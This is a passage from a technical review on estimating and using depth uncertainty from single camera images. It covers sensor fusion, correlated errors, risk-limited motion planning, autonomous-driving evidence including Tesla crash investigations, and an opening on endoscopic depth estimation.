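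Errors in the camera's own parameters widen the needle. A one-degree error in the estimated heading moves a point at 50 m sideways by 0.87 m. *FoundationCov* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) predicts uncertainties for depth, focal length and the camera's motion, and combines all three in the covariance of each point. It adds small output networks to DA3, VGGT and VGGT's successor, VGGT-Ω, and leaves the original weights unchanged. On datasets outside the training set, the predicted standard deviations were typically within a factor of 1.6 of the actual errors.

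### Combining the camera with a second sensor

Suppose the camera puts an obstacle at 50 m with a standard deviation of 5 m, and a radar puts it at 44 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weighted average gives each measurement a weight of one over its variance:

fused distance = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

fused variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

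The camera's weight is 1/25 = 0.04 and the radar's is 1, so the fused distance is (2 + 44) / 1.04 = 44.2 m. The table shows what happens when the camera's real standard deviation is 5 m but the network reports a different value.

| Camera's stated error | Camera's share of the weight | Fused distance | Stated error of the result | Real error of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1% | 44.1 m | 1.00 m | 0.99 m |
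| 5 m | 4% | 44.2 m | 0.98 m | 0.98 m |
| 0.5 m | 80% | 48.8 m | 0.45 m | 4.0 m |

In the last row, the actual error of the fused distance is four times that of the radar alone, although its stated error is below half a metre. Overconfidence is therefore harmful in itself, because it gives a poor measurement more weight than a good one. Overstating the error by a factor of two barely reduces accuracy here.

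Weights depend on the square of the stated error, so moderate overconfidence also matters. On KITTI, MonoProb's errors were nearly twice as large as stated, so its depths would get almost four times the weight they should, and about nine times at close range. Kim and Huang note that dense mapping systems already weight or reject each depth measurement by its uncertainty, which engineers often set by hand as a function of distance.

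Comparing the sensors' disagreement with its expected size can catch some of these cases. Here the two sensors disagree by 6 m. With standard deviations of 5 m for the camera and 1 m for the other sensor, the expected disagreement is √(25 + 1) = 5.1 m, so 6 m is unremarkable. If the camera's stated standard deviation is 0.5 m, the expected disagreement is 1.1 m, and 6 m is more than five times that. At least one of the stated errors must then be wrong, but the check does not show which.

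Li and colleagues measured how weighting affects mapping with a moving camera, whose estimated path slowly drifts from the true one. When the camera returns to a place it has already seen, the program can link the two visits and correct the drift between them, which is called loop closure. The result depends on how much weight these links get relative to the frame-to-frame estimates. With VGGT-Ω on the Aria dataset, the average path error was 0.93 m without links. Adding links with equal weights raised it to 2.06 m, and weighting the same links by the model's own confidence gave 2.04 m. Weighting them by the predicted covariances reduced the error to 0.35 m.

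In two complete mapping systems, the predicted covariances reduced the path error by an average of 45% over four datasets, but in one configuration on Oxford Spires, a large outdoor dataset, the error rose from 3.8 to 4.4 m. One of the two systems ran without the motion-sensor settings its developers had tuned for each dataset, which may have weakened the baseline.

### Why pixel errors do not average out

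An obstacle usually covers many pixels, and it is tempting to average them. For n pixels whose errors have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If 100 pixels each have a standard deviation of 2 m, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2 m when the errors are independent and 1.8 m when their correlation is 0.8. In the correlated case, each error is effectively the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1.79 m and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.89 m. Averaging shrinks the individual part, but even a million pixels would not reduce the shared part. A car that wrongly assumed independence and kept a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, as in the earlier braking example, would allow 0.6 m when it needed 5.5 m.

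Depth errors from one photograph are likely to be correlated. If the network misestimates the focal length or the size of the room, every depth is off by the same factor.

Correlation does help when only the difference between two depths matters, because the shared error cancels. The difference between two of these pixels has a standard deviation of 1.3 m at a correlation of 0.8, compared with 2.8 m if the errors are independent. A robot may therefore estimate the height of a step more accurately than its distance, but per-pixel variances alone don't capture this.

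Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Single Image Depth Prediction Made Better*, model the errors of a whole depth map together. For an image of 480 by 640 pixels, the full covariance matrix has about 94 billion entries, so their network predicts a compressed version:

Σ = Ψ Ψᵀ + σ² I

Here I is the identity matrix, σ² is a small independent variance, and Ψ has one row per pixel and a modest number of columns. Each column describes a pattern of correlated errors across pixels. A column of equal values describes a shift of the entire map, and with that column alone the training loss is almost the same as the scale-invariant error of Eigen and colleagues. Accuracy stopped improving at about 128 columns, and using that many reduces the matrix to 39 million numbers.

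Depth maps drawn at random from this distribution keep surfaces intact, while maps drawn with independent errors scatter the points of a flat towel along their lines of sight. With ten dropout runs per image, the joint model also gave the true depth maps a much higher likelihood than independent Gaussians on both KITTI and NYU Depth V2. Switching an existing network, NeWCRFs, to the joint model's loss, with no other changes, lowered its relative depth error on NYU from 0.095 to 0.086. However, a higher likelihood does not show that the shared errors are the right size.

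The same work shows how to keep the joint information in an ensemble or a set of dropout runs. The difference between each run's depth map and the average map becomes another column of Ψ. If one run predicts depths 10% larger than average across a whole room, its column records one shared error, whereas per-pixel variances would represent it as thousands of separate errors. *Generating and Exploiting Probabilistic Monocular Depth Estimates* (2019) instead uses a network that generates many possible depth maps for each small patch of the image. It then uses the overlaps between patches to combine these into a distribution over the whole map.

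FoundationCov treats the errors at different pixels as independent. This assumption matters more for risk than for weighting. If every error estimate is too small by the same factor, the weights keep their proportions and the fused distance is unchanged, but the error estimate for that distance is too small by the same factor.

### Leaving out the least certain points

A program can also use uncertainty to discard points. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues tested this by estimating how a camera moved between two images. They used their ensemble of 18 networks to predict depth for 1,408 pairs of images from SceneNet and turned each depth map into a cloud of points. They then aligned the two clouds from each pair using iterative closest point, an algorithm that matches each point in one cloud with the nearest point in the other, finds the rotation and shift that bring the matched points together,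 and repeats until the result settles.

| Share of points kept | Translation error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.190 m | 1.89° |
| 99% | 0.190 m | 1.91° |
| 95% | 0.179 m | 1.89° |
| 90% | 0.182 m | 1.85° |
| 75% | 0.188 m | 1.94° |
| 50% | 0.216 m | 1.91° |
| 30% | 0.238 m | 1.99° |

Dropping the most uncertain 5% of points cut the translation error by 6% but barely changed the rotation error. In the researchers' illustrated example, the most uncertain points lay at the edges of objects. Keeping only the most certain 30% raised the translation error by a quarter, which the researchers attribute to losing too many points. The remaining points may also be a poor selection, since a cloud that is mostly one flat wall can slide along that wall without changing the fit.

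The benefit is small, and the 5% figure is the best of several tried on the same pairs. The test also left out pairs for which the alignment had not clearly converged. Still, the test shows that filtering can work with badly calibrated uncertainties, because this ensemble's intervals on SceneNet almost never contained the true depth.

### Planning with a limit on risk

When obstacle positions are represented by probability distributions, no path is certain to be free of collisions. A chance constraint requires the probability of a collision to stay below a set limit ε. Among the paths that satisfy it, the planner chooses the best by some other measure, such as travel time. A chance constraint fixes the acceptable risk in advance, whereas the expected-cost rule described earlier weighs risk against the drawbacks of caution.

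If the clearance between robot and obstacle is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the robot needs a clearance of at least d₀, the constraint becomes

μ ≥ d₀ + z · s

where z depends only on the limit and is 2.33 for a limit of 1%. A robot that needs 0.35 m must then plan for an expected clearance of 0.58 m if s is 0.1 m, and 1.05 m if s is 0.3 m.

*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) applies such a limit on collision probability to a whole planned path. According to the paper, if a model has estimated the distribution, the guarantee applies only to that estimate. If the real errors are twice as large as estimated, a nominal limit of 1% allows a real risk of 12%.

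Other planners divide the risk limit among the points of a path. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) does this for robots with many joints. If 50 points share a limit of 1% equally, each may have a risk of only 0.02%, and z rises from 2.33 to 3.54. This is safe but can be far too strict, because one depth error affects every point near the same obstacle, and adding up the risks counts it many times.

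*MonoMPC* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) avoids the division. It uses Depth Anything V2 to turn the camera image into a set of points. A second network takes these points and a candidate sequence of speeds and turns, and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the smallest clearance along the motion. A laser scanner supplies the true clearances for training. While driving, the planner tries a batch of motions, keeps those with low risk and good progress, and searches for better ones near them.

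Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's own uncertainty. In a simple version, engineers record the largest depth error in each of 99 sample environments and use the 95th smallest of these errors as a safety margin. In a new environment drawn in the same way, there is at least a 95% chance that every error stays within the margin. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) applies conformal prediction to robot navigation and accounts for how a robot's movements change which images it captures. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) extends it to maps that also label objects, without assuming that the sensor's noise is known. The guarantee still doesn't hold in kinds of environment the sample did not represent.

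### What to do when the risk is too high

Slowing down is the most flexible response. The earlier car has a reaction time of 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² and has a risk limit of 0.1%. If it estimates that an obstacle is 50 m away, with a standard deviation of 2 m, it can travel at up to 20.1 m/s. The limit falls to 17.6 m/s for a standard deviation of 5 m and 12.4 m/s for 10 m. The car keeps moving in every case and gains time to take more images.

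Taking a second image helps only if the errors in its depth estimate differ from those in the first. Averaging two estimates that each have a standard deviation of 5 m reduces it to 3.5 m if their errors are independent, but only to 4.7 m if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A second image from a new viewpoint therefore helps more than one from the same place. Earlier images can also show what has since left the camera's view. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gave its collision network the last two seconds of images as well as the current one. In one of the paper's examples, a planned motion passed within 0.12 m of an obstacle that had left the camera's view. *MonoMPC*, which uses a single image, classified the motion as safe, while the newer network classified it as unsafe.

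A different type of sensor is better still, because its errors have different causes. The radar in the example above reduced the standard deviation from 5 m to about 1 m. (For a surgical robot, a light touch on the tissue can play this part.)

Stopping suits a slow ground robot, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, and a drone has to keep flying. Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needs 5 s to take over, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time, beyond the 80 m range of the usual KITTI tests. A handover can therefore help with a lasting problem such as fog, but not with sudden uncertainty about an object ahead.

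### The cost of excessive caution

Each of these responses has drawbacks, and a system that flags risk everywhere may do nothing useful. Suppose a robot needs 0.35 m of clearance from its centre and has to drive through the middle of a gap 2 m wide. With a total risk limit of 1%, or 0.5% for each side, it may pass only if the standard deviation of each wall's position is below 0.25 m. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m, the planner rejects the gap even though there is 0.65 m to spare on each side. If the robot then stays still, the uncertainty may never fall.

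In robot trials, Sharma and colleagues compared *MonoMPC* with standard navigation software that built its obstacle map directly from the estimated depths. With a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, the standard software collided in 25% of 60 runs and got stuck in another 52%. In some runs, depth errors had placed false obstacles near the goal, and the safety padding around them left no way to reach it. *MonoMPC* collided in 6.6% of runs and never got stuck.

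Approximations in the planner can make it more cautious than the sensor's uncertainty warrants. *Chance-Constrained Motion Planning using Modeled Distance-to-Collision Functions* (2021) notes that earlier planners enclosed robots and obstacles in simplified bounds to keep the calculation manageable. This inflated the estimated risk and produced winding paths.

For these reasons, the 2026 planner penalizes exceeding the risk limit instead of forbidding it. It can exceed the limit slightly if doing so allows enough progress, and it learns from human demonstrations how to balance risk and progress in each scene. It collided in 0 to 7% of runs in three test courses, compared with 23 to 70% for *MonoMPC*, and drove more than twice as fast, at about 0.8 m/s. Low speed alone had evidently not made the older planner safe. But the two planners differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate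 the effect of the penalty. Each collision rate also comes from only 30 runs among stationary cardboard boxes, and even zero collisions in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

### Judging uncertainty by its effect on the task

The usual scores for uncertainty weight every pixel equally, although an error on a distant building rarely matters and one on the nearest obstacle may cause a crash. They also ignore the correlations between pixel errors that determine the error of a whole object. An alternative is to measure how often a robot collides and how quickly it completes its route when it uses a given source of uncertainty estimates. Both measures are needed because a robot can avoid collisions by not moving.

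In *MonoMPC*, Sharma and colleagues compare three versions of the clearance network. They trained the first with the Gaussian loss alone. For the second, they added a training goal that the predicted distribution give a low risk for motions that were actually safe and a high risk for unsafe ones. The third had a variance close to zero, which made it practically deterministic.

| Version of the clearance network | Collisions in 60 runs | Average speed |
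|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss and risk training | 6.6% | 0.32 m/s |
| Gaussian loss only | 28.3% | 0.35 m/s |
| Variance close to zero | 41.5% | 0.52 m/s |

The first two versions predicted similar mean clearances and drove at similar speeds, so the fourfold difference in collisions most likely comes from the variance. The version without risk training had larger and more scattered variances, which often made free space look dangerous. The deterministic version did worst, but it also drove much faster, which may account for part of its result.

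A drawback of training for the task is that it rewards whatever variance leads to the right decision about a motion, which may not be the true variance of the clearance. A robot with weaker brakes or a wider body would need different decisions, so the learned variance might not suit it. Sharma and colleagues ran their 2026 system unchanged on a small drone, but only as a demonstration, and reported no collision rate. A calibrated distribution over depths would be easier to reuse, since each robot's planner could compute its own risks from it.

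## What is the evidence from autonomous driving?

Sharma and colleagues tested their planners on small robots moving slower than walking pace. A car on a fast road has far less time to correct a bad estimate, and engineers cannot let it crash to measure its crash rate. The case for using uncertainty in a car's decisions therefore rests mostly on argument, accident records and simulation.

### Errors in a chain of modules

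*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known argument for passing uncertainty between the stages of a self-driving car's software. Perception turns sensor readings into objects and positions, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and a decision stage chooses the car's own motion. A mistake in one stage becomes the input of the next, so stages that are each acceptable alone can be dangerous together. If three stages are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 97% of the time. The paper concludes that every stage should output probabilities and accept them as input, and that the software should not commit to a single answer until the car has to act.

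Their example is a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. The perception system detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the perception system passes on only its best guess, the prediction system has no information indicating a turn. If it also passes on its uncertainty, the prediction system can compute the probability that the road will be blocked, and the car can slow down.

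The example is hypothetical and has no numbers, but invented ones show the mechanism. Suppose an oncoming driver who is signalling turns 90% of the time, and one who isn't turns 5% of the time. Perception gives a 40% chance that the indicator is on. If the system rounds this to "off", it calculates a 5% chance of a turn. If it uses the 40% instead, it calculates 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%. A car that slows whenever the chance exceeds 10% would slow only in the second case.

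The benefit depends entirely on the network giving the indicator a 40% chance of being on. If an overconfident network put that chance at only 2%, the chance of a turn would be 6.7%, and the car would continue as it did with the hard guess. McAllister and colleagues accept this and call it imperative that each stage's probabilities match its true uncertainty. The calibration results on KITTI show how far depth networks are from meeting that condition.

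The proposal includes depth estimation among its perception tasks. In its only depth example, a network that compares two camera views misjudges the depth of a red car's reflective, transparent window but marks the window as highly uncertain. This is the desired behaviour, but one image cannot show how often it occurs. For depth, McAllister and colleagues would rather reduce large failures than gain millimetres of precision, so they recommend threshold accuracy.

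In 2017, McAllister and colleagues described practical difficulties in passing uncertainty from perception to prediction and planning. One way is to send samples, but if perception sends 20 possible scenes and prediction draws 20 futures for each, the planner has 400 futures to check before every move, which is hard to do in real time. A map of the chance that each patch of road is occupied takes less computation. To make it, the software weights every object by its probability of existing and spreads that probability over the object's possible positions. A pedestrian with a 50% chance of being real, spread evenly over ten patches, adds 5% to each. McAllister and colleagues knew of no prediction method that took uncertain inputs, and they warned that the errors of all these approximations could accumulate from one stage to the next.

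Some of their technical advice has held up less well. They suggested Monte Carlo dropout as a practical starting point and doubted that uncertainties from ensembles could be combined meaningfully across stages. In later depth benchmarks, dropout was often weaker than ensembles, and on unfamiliar indoor scenes, adding it to a learned variance brought almost no improvement. This doesn't weaken the main argument, which depends on good probabilities, whatever method produces them.

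### The white trailer of May 2016

On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry turning left across the road, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. McAllister and colleagues cite the crash as an example of an error passing from one component to the next, in which the perception system mistook the white side of the trailer for bright sky and the planner acted on the mistake. Kendall and Gal, who opened their 2017 paper with the same crash, argued that a system able to assign high uncertainty to this error could have made a better decision and would likely have avoided the disaster.

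Official investigators reached different conclusions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a safety defect. It found that automatic emergency brakes of that generation were built to prevent rear-end collisions and could not be relied on when a vehicle crossed the car's path. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, reported in September 2017 that Tesla's system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and did not identify this one. The Board named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. It said the inattention came from overreliance on the automation, which Tesla's design had permitted.

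The bright-sky account comes from Tesla, which wrote in June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against the sky. The car also had a forward radar, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that it ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid needless braking. Neither agency traced the crash to a wrong depth estimate, and a failure to detect or classify the trailer would fit the published facts equally well.

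There was probably time to stop. NHTSA estimated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds before the crash. At 74 mph (33 m/s), the car covered about 230 m in that time. Assuming the reaction time and brakes of the earlier example, it needed about 108 m to stop. An attentive driver could have waited more than three seconds and still stopped in time, as could a system whose sensors detected the trailer from about 230 m away.

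Uncertainty estimates could have prevented the crash only if the network had assigned high uncertainty to its reading of the trailer and the software had a rule to brake for an uncertain object across the road. The second condition conflicts with what both agencies found about the system's design. The first may not have held either. In the tests by Hornauer and colleagues, several networks gave lower uncertainty for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. In addition, a laser gets no return from the sky, so training on laser depths does not constrain a network's uncertainty for surfaces that look like sky. Kendall and Gal did not test their counterfactual. It is a reasonable conjecture about how a different system might have behaved, but the crash itself is weak evidence for it.

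### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

A current federal investigation bears more directly on whether a car can detect its own limits. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver supervises, using only cameras to perceive the road. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. According to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, this is the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

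NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six more incidents that NHTSA intended to examine. The alleged defect is a failure of what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver.

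In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the alert was again missing or late. In each of these further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 on a highway in Arizona. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that a 71-year-old woman had left her car to help direct traffic after an accident in the sun's glare, when a Model Y with FSD engaged struck her at high speed. The glare that had caused the first accident was therefore still present for the second, and a late alert would have been almost useless because a driver needs time to take over. Her family's lawyer confirmed a settlement with Tesla in June 2026.

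Tesla built the degradation detection system in 2021, when it began to phase out radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), it did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also noted Tesla's public statement of April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

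The agency's next step was a letter with 24 detailed requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. Many of them resemble the tests that researchers apply to an uncertainty estimate. NHTSA asks for:

- the confidence value at which each alert appears;
- the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the software, with the number of fog, glare and dust images in their training and test data;
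- the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- the delay from the moment an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, and from there to an alert.

Since April 2023, Tesla has made changes to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. In another request, NHTSA asks whether these changes increased the number of missed hazards. The trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards is severe for any alarm that runs continuously. A detector that checked ten images a second and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, independently of the rest, would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Drivers would soon ignore it or switch it off. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays genuine alerts. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning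 from red to yellow and removed its chime.

NHTSA has recently treated unnecessary braking as the lesser danger. On the same day as the letter, the agency closed a separate evaluation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). That decision is consistent with the earlier braking example's assumption that a needless stop does far less harm than a collision, but it doesn't show how many needless stops drivers will tolerate.

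Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on false braking and driver alerts (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of its investigation. It has raised concerns about a defect but has not determined that one exists.

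The crashes are good evidence that a driving system can lose much of its view in ordinary weather without detecting the loss in time. They do not give a failure rate, because the documents contain no figure for the distance driven in such conditions, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The documents also do not describe how FSD estimates depth or whether it attaches an uncertainty to the result, so the case is not evidence for or against either kind of depth network. McAllister and colleagues mention an over-exposed image as a source of data uncertainty, and a network trained on enough glare might learn to predict larger errors in such images. A planner could then slow the car gradually as the view got worse, well before the driver needed a warning, though the investigation did not test that design.

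### Experiments with planners and controllers

Researchers have since tested parts of the chain, mostly on recorded data or in simulation. Some of the clearest results concern the link from perception to prediction. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2022) observed that most prediction methods take only the most likely position of each road user, which makes their forecasts overconfident. They also gave the forecasting network the uncertainty of each position, and changed its loss so that the forecasts had to reflect that uncertainty. The forecasts became better calibrated in simulation and on real driving data.

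Gu, Song and colleagues (2024) did something similar for maps in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*. Their networks use the car's sensors to map the lanes and kerbs around it. Attaching an uncertainty to each part of the map improved forecasts of other vehicles' paths by up to 15% on the nuScenes dataset and made training converge up to 50% faster. This directly supports the claim that a later stage can use an earlier stage's uncertainty estimates. However, these are the best results among several combinations of methods, and the forecasts were tested on recorded traffic, which could not react to them. Neither experiment shows that a car would have driven more safely.

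Other experiments measure uncertainty in the control outputs. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, studied networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands, and used uncertainty to predict crashes up to five seconds ahead, or 100 m at 20 m/s. The most promising measure was mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual runs. It measures disagreement between runs and excludes ambiguity they share. If every run gives left and right an even chance, the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero. If half the runs are certain of left and half are certain of right, it is one bit.

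Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2020) extended this work in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. They tested Bayesian steering networks in a driving simulator and estimated, with a statistical guarantee, the probability that a network would keep the car safe for a set time in a given scenario. They compared several approximations to the posterior and concluded that the uncertainties could greatly help with decisions such as when to act to avoid a collision.

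A guarantee of this kind comes from repeated sampling. One draws a set of weights, simulates the drive, records whether it stayed safe, and repeats. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of safe drives lies within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, after

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

drives. An answer to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 drives, and one to within a single point at 99% confidence takes 26,492. The guarantee covers only the error from drawing a finite sample. It carries over to a real road only as far as the simulated pedestrians, lighting and cameras are realistic, and an estimate to within one point is still very coarse for a hazard that should kill almost nobody.

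*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, by Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), including McAllister and Gal, comes closest to the 2017 proposal. It describes a planner that uses an ensemble of models trained on expert driving. Each model rates how likely an expert would be to follow a candidate path, and a cautious version of the planner picks the path whose lowest rating is highest. If three models rate a swerve at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and braking at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the swerve has the higher average, but the cautious planner brakes because one model rates the swerve as very unlikely for an expert.

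This planner outperformed all the alternatives that Filos and colleagues tried on simulated scenes unlike those in training. A variant asked a human driver for help when the models disagreed too much and learned from the answer. Filos and colleagues claim only that the method detects and recovers from some distribution shifts. It also depends on the models disagreeing, and Sudhakar and colleagues later found that ten depth networks could agree on badly wrong distances when the scene was strange enough.

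Neither these five experiments nor the work by Schratter and colleagues took their uncertainty from a single-image depth network. In this literature, only Sharma and colleagues ran closed-loop trials that start from estimated depth, and their robots were far slower than a car. The evidence for each step of the argument is therefore better than the evidence for all the steps together in a real vehicle.

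### More kinds of sensor, or cameras alone

A car with a laser scanner or radar measures distance directly, which weakens the case for elaborate uncertainty estimates in a depth network. Sun glare does not affect radar, and a laser scanner emits its own light. Fog scatters laser light but barely hinders radar. McAllister and colleagues themselves recommend combining different types of sensors because one type can make up for the physical limits of another.

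The gain depends on how independent the failures are. If the cameras miss a stopped vehicle once in 1,000 encounters and the radar once in 100, both miss it once in 100,000 when their failures are unrelated. If one camera failure in twenty has a cause that also defeats the radar, both miss it about six times in 100,000. The 2016 crash appears to have been such a case, because the high white trailer was hard to see on camera and the radar's software could easily have filtered it out as a road sign.

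Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, combines cameras, laser scanners and radar. The Verge Today (2024) contrasts this with Musk's view that companies relying on such sensors are "doomed". Tesla's case for relying on cameras is stronger than that remark suggests. People drive mainly by sight, and roads, signs and signals are designed for it. Cameras are cheap and have high resolution, so Tesla can put several on every car and train on footage from millions of cars. Overlapping views and video also give FSD much more information about depth than one photograph contains.

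Musk's more serious objection, made in August 2025, is that radar and laser scanners reduce safety because the software has to decide which sensor to believe when they disagree. The problem is real. If a car brakes whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both, and if it brakes only when both agree, it fails to brake for any obstacle that either one misses. But if the size of each sensor's errors is known, the software can weight the sensors accordingly, as in the fusion example. A large disagreement also warns that at least one sensor is wrong. A car with only cameras avoids the disagreement but still has the cameras' errors. Musk's objection is therefore largely an argument for knowing each sensor's uncertainty, which is McAllister and colleagues' point.

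According to 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet that relays Electrek's reporting, Musk conceded privately in writing that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but held that no satisfactory radar was available. In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA demands all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras in these crashes. The document's contents are not public, and we can infer little from its title alone.

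Waymo's cars have a better accident record than human drivers, but the difference can't be attributed to their sensors alone from these statistics. In a study carried out by Waymo, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. Waymo's cars also have detailed maps and operate in selected cities, so the difference reflects the whole system. A direct comparison with FSD would be even harder, because a human supervises FSD and prevents some of its crashes. Measuring what radar or a laser scanner adds would require running the same car and software with and without it on the same roads.

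### Driving without a depth map

Another view is that a car doesn't need to estimate depth explicitly. In end-to-end driving, one network learns to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, without having to compute distances along the way. Tesla has presented FSD as such a system since 2024. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Waymo, adapts a large multimodal model to turn camera images into a planned path. The paper lists the model's lack of laser and radar input among its limitations.

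McAllister and colleagues saw merit in joint training. A perception network trained alone may give errors in the outline of a cloud as much weight as errors in the vehicle straight ahead, whereas training on the final driving task gives more weight to the errors that affect driving. They also identified a weakness in the modular chain that adding uncertainty makes worse. The chain predicts how other road users will move before it chooses the car's motion, as though they would not react to the car. Their possible positions three to ten seconds ahead may cover the whole road, leaving no path for a planner that avoids them all. Merging into traffic works because other drivers make room, so the software has to consider their movements and the car's together.

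Joint training needs a great deal of data, because the relationship between images and driving commands is complex and a command gives little information about which part of the image mattered. McAllister and colleagues therefore propose keeping intermediate outputs such as depth and object classes, both to guide the training and to let people check how the network interpreted the scene. Without these outputs, an engineer who watches a car fail to brake cannot easily tell whether the network missed the obstacle, misjudged its distance, or got both right but chose the wrong action.

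An end-to-end network still has to represent uncertainty somewhere. If half the drivers in its training data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs the average command steers into the obstacle, just as a depth network that averages two surfaces places a point in the empty air between them. Predicting a distribution over paths avoids this, and an ensemble such as that of Filos and colleagues can also estimate uncertainty about unfamiliar scenes. In *MonoMPC*, training the uncertainty on the risk of each motion led to far fewer collisions than training it on clearance alone, which suggests that uncertainty may be best estimated close to the decision.

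A probability assigned to a path can be as overconfident as one assigned to a distance, and its calibration may be harder to check. A laser scanner can measure the true depth at thousands of points in every image, but the true risk of a path can be estimated only from crashes and near misses, which are rare.

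## What is the evidence from endoscopy and surgical robotics?

An endoscope is a thin tube with a camera and a lamp at its tip. Doctors use it to inspect the colon, stomach or airways, and surgeons operate with instruments beside it. Most flexible endoscopes have room for only one camera and no depth sensor, so there are fewer alternatives to single-image depth estimation here than in a car.

Several tasks need these distances. A surgical robot that advances an instrument a few millimetres too far can perforate the bowel wall. A map of the visible surface could show which parts of the colon a doctor has not yet inspected. Depth also determines the estimated size of a polyp, a growth on the lining. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizing monocular colonoscopy image depth estimation* that size affects the choice of treatment.

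By the pinhole formula, a polyp's width is proportional to its depth, so a 13% error in depth causes a 13% error in width. Suppose a polyp appears to be 9 mm wide and 30 mm away, and the standard deviation of the depth is 4 mm. The standard deviation of the width is then 1.2 mm, and there is a 20% chance that the polyp is at least 10 mm wide, the size at which doctors commonly class a polyp as large.

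### Why depth is hard inside the body

Self-supervised training reconstructs one view from another, which works only if surfaces keep their appearance and the scene stays still. Neither is true inside the body. The endoscope's lamp moves with the camera, so every surface changes brightness between frames and bright reflections shift across the wet tissue. Tissue also deforms when the patient breathes or an instrument pushes on it. The lining has little texture to match, and folds, bubbles, fluid and smoke hide parts of it.

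Supervised training needs measured depths, and almost none exist for patients. Researchers instead use computer-generated organs, physical models called phantoms, or scans of animal organs outside the body (ex vivo). Using the trained network on any patient therefore involves a distribution shift.

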